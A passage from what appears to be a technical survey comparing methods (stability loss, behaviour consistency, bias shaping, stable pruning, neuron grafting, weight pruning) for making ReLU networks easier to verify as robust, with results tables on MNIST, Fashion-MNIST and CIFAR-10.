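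At a radius of 0.2, the verifier could hardly handle the network trained without behaviour consistency, but it proved almost half of the images robust on the one trained with it. At 0.3, it proved none within the 120-second limit. More than half of M3's roughly 48,000 ReLUs were stable at that radius, but about 22,800 were still unstable. The smallest network had a slightly lower share of stable neurons at 0.3 but only about 2,500 unstable ones, and the verifier proved 60.1% of the images robust.

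The result of the combined training in the last row is more surprising, because it produced practically the same share of stable neurons as behaviour consistency alone, yet the verifier proved 38.9% of the images robust instead of none. The stability loss may have narrowed the intervals of the neurons that stayed unstable, but Liu and colleagues don't report the interval widths.

Results on the other datasets were mixed. On Fashion-MNIST, their method was the only one with any verified images on M3 at radius 0.3 (17.4%), but its standard accuracy of 81.6% was 5 to 8 points below that of the other methods. On the middle-sized network at the same radius, the original stability loss did better, with 30.0% of images verified against 17.4%.

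On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, ordinary adversarial training verified 49.0% and 51.0% on the two smaller networks, compared with 42.0% and 44.0% for behaviour consistency. Its standard accuracy was also 11 and 15 points higher. On the largest network, behaviour consistency verified 39.0% and the next-best method 24.0%. At 8/255, no method used alone verified more than 7.5% on any of these networks, but combining the stability loss with behaviour consistency raised the share verified on the smallest one from 1% to 14%.

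Because the accuracies differed so much, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks to similar standard accuracies at 2/255. Their method then had the highest share of images verified in every accuracy range. Each CIFAR-10 result is based on 200 images, and all training used one random seed.

### Shifting biases and pruning nearly stable neurons

Xu and colleagues compared the stability loss with two methods of their own, using five seeds for every setting. Bias Shaping finds neurons that are almost stable and shifts their biases just enough to make them stable, as in the example at the start of this section. Stable Pruning finds unstable neurons whose upper bound is only slightly above zero and deletes them. A neuron with the interval [−1, 0.05] never outputs more than 0.05, so setting its output to zero changes little. Training can then adjust the remaining neurons and even restore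 a deleted one.

The stability loss was usually the best choice when standard accuracy had to stay the same. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers, it raised the share of stable neurons by 26 percentage points without reducing accuracy. Bias Shaping added another 7 points but reduced accuracy by just over one point. With a similar loss of accuracy, it let α,β-CROWN solve 1.67 times as many queries as on the normally trained network.

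Stable Pruning is a pruning method that uses zeros to make neurons stable. On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, it gave the largest increase in stability without a loss of accuracy, but its lead over the other methods was only about one percentage point. Xu and colleagues suggest that large networks can tolerate pruning because they have more neurons than they need.

*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to networks inside optimisation problems. For each unstable neuron, it penalises the smaller of −l and u, which is the smallest shift that would make the neuron stable. It also targets the width of the bounds separately, since narrower bounds tighten the relaxation even when no neuron becomes stable.

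### Why counting unstable neurons is not enough

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out that each neuron made stable halves the worst-case search. Real searches usually stop much earlier, and how early depends on both the bounds and the number of unstable neurons.

Han and Kim's comparison with certified training on the four-layer CIFAR-10 network makes this clear. The last column gives the training time.

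| Training, epsilon 2/255 | Unstable neurons | Standard accuracy | Verified accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds only | 1.5% | 61.5% | 49.5% | 77 min |
| MTL-IBP | 7.4% | 71.5% | 57.0% | 183 min |
| CTBench, a library of certified training methods | 5.7% | 71.0% | 58.3% | 184 min |
| Han and Kim's grafting | 5.1% | 73.2% | 51.6% | 39 min |

The network with the fewest unstable neurons had the lowest verified accuracy, partly because it classified fewer images correctly. MTL-IBP left more unstable neurons than grafting, but its verified accuracy was 5.4 points higher. Grafting had the highest standard accuracy and took about a fifth of the training time of the two strongest methods, so it may be useful when certified training would take too long.

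Liu and colleagues' results on Fashion-MNIST support the same conclusion. On the middle-sized network at 0.3, 12.6% of neurons were stable after training with the stability loss and 57.4% after training with behaviour consistency, but the verifier proved more images robust on the network trained with the stability loss. The two networks' accuracies under attack were almost equal, at 58.9% and 59.5% respectively, so a difference in robustness is unlikely to explain this result.

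*SART* (2026) argues that the number of integer variables need not equal the number of unstable neurons, although the usual rule is one variable per neuron. In the counterexample above, for instance, the neurons max(s, 0) and max(−s, 0) are never on together, so one variable can describe both.

### What a fully stable network can and cannot do

If every neuron is stable throughout a region, the network is linear there. Let m be the correct class's score minus a wrong class's score at the original image, and let g be the vector of rates at which this difference changes with each pixel. The smallest difference in the region is then exactly

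m − epsilon·‖g‖₁.

The verifier needs only one pass through the network to compute m and one gradient to compute g, with no search. Stability makes robustness easy to check but doesn't guarantee it. With m = 1 and an epsilon of 0.1, the image is robust against that class if ‖g‖₁ is 9 and has a counterexample if it is 11. Robustness has to come from something else, such as adversarial training or small weights.

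Stability makes a neuron linear only around a particular image, whereas a grafted neuron is linear for every possible input. If Chen and colleagues had grafted every neuron, the network would have been a single linear function of the pixels, however many layers it had. This helps explain why grafting 80% of the neurons lowered the large network's accuracy so much.

Training for stability avoids that permanent loss, but it also restricts what the network can do, because the boundaries at which neurons switch must stay away from the images. A larger radius keeps these boundaries out of more of the input space. CIFAR-10 networks lost much more accuracy than MNIST networks under both kinds of method.

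### What sparsity adds to stability

Removing weights still has advantages that making neurons linear does not. A grafted neuron keeps all its weights, so its equation in the verifier's linear program stays the same length. Deleting small weights shortens these equations, which probably explains why it cut Xiao and colleagues' build times. A pruned network can also need less storage and less computation in use, while Chen and colleagues state that grafting does not speed up the network itself. The extra bookkeeping for grafting also raised training time per batch from 0.076 to 0.123 seconds.

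Removing weights also has a practical advantage over making neurons linear, because a network with zeros in its weight matrices needs no special treatment in verification or ordinary use. α,β-CROWN needed added support for layers that mix ReLUs with linear neurons, and Xu and colleagues object that such layers need special treatment in both settings.

Saving the verifier's memory is a weaker reason to remove weights. Modern verifiers use most of their memory for unstable neurons rather than weights, so grafting can save memory without setting any weights to zero. Either grafting or pruning half of the neurons made the 17-million-parameter network fit on the graphics card. However, the three pruning methods left it with a verified accuracy of at most 2%, because they did not target the unstable neurons.

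Sparsity and stability can also work together. Chen and colleagues added other methods to grafting on the four-layer CIFAR-10 network.

| Method | Unstable neurons | Standard accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grafting alone | 5.36% | 74.08% | 50.40% |
| With the stability loss | 5.71% | 75.95% | 51.90% |
| With an L1 penalty | 5.83% | 76.31% | 51.90% |
| With small weights deleted | 5.88% | 76.29% | 52.50% |
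| With all three | 5.73% | 76.15% | 52.55% |

Each addition to grafting raised verified accuracy by 1.5 to 2.1 points, and using all three was hardly better than deleting small weights alone. The gains came mostly from better classification, since verified accuracy barely changed as a share of standard accuracy. It was 68% with grafting alone, 68% with the L1 penalty and 69% with small weights deleted. Stability does not explain the gains, because the share of unstable neurons rose slightly.

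Han and Kim's combination had a much larger effect on the 17-million-parameter network, raising verified accuracy from 32.3% to 51.4%. But they added the slope loss, the L1 penalty and the deletion of 30% of the weights together, so how much the zeros contributed is unknown. The slope loss probably caused much of the improvement, because the share of unstable neurons fell from 8.8% to 1.2%, while the same penalty and pruning with the older selection and stability loss only reduced it to 8.4%.
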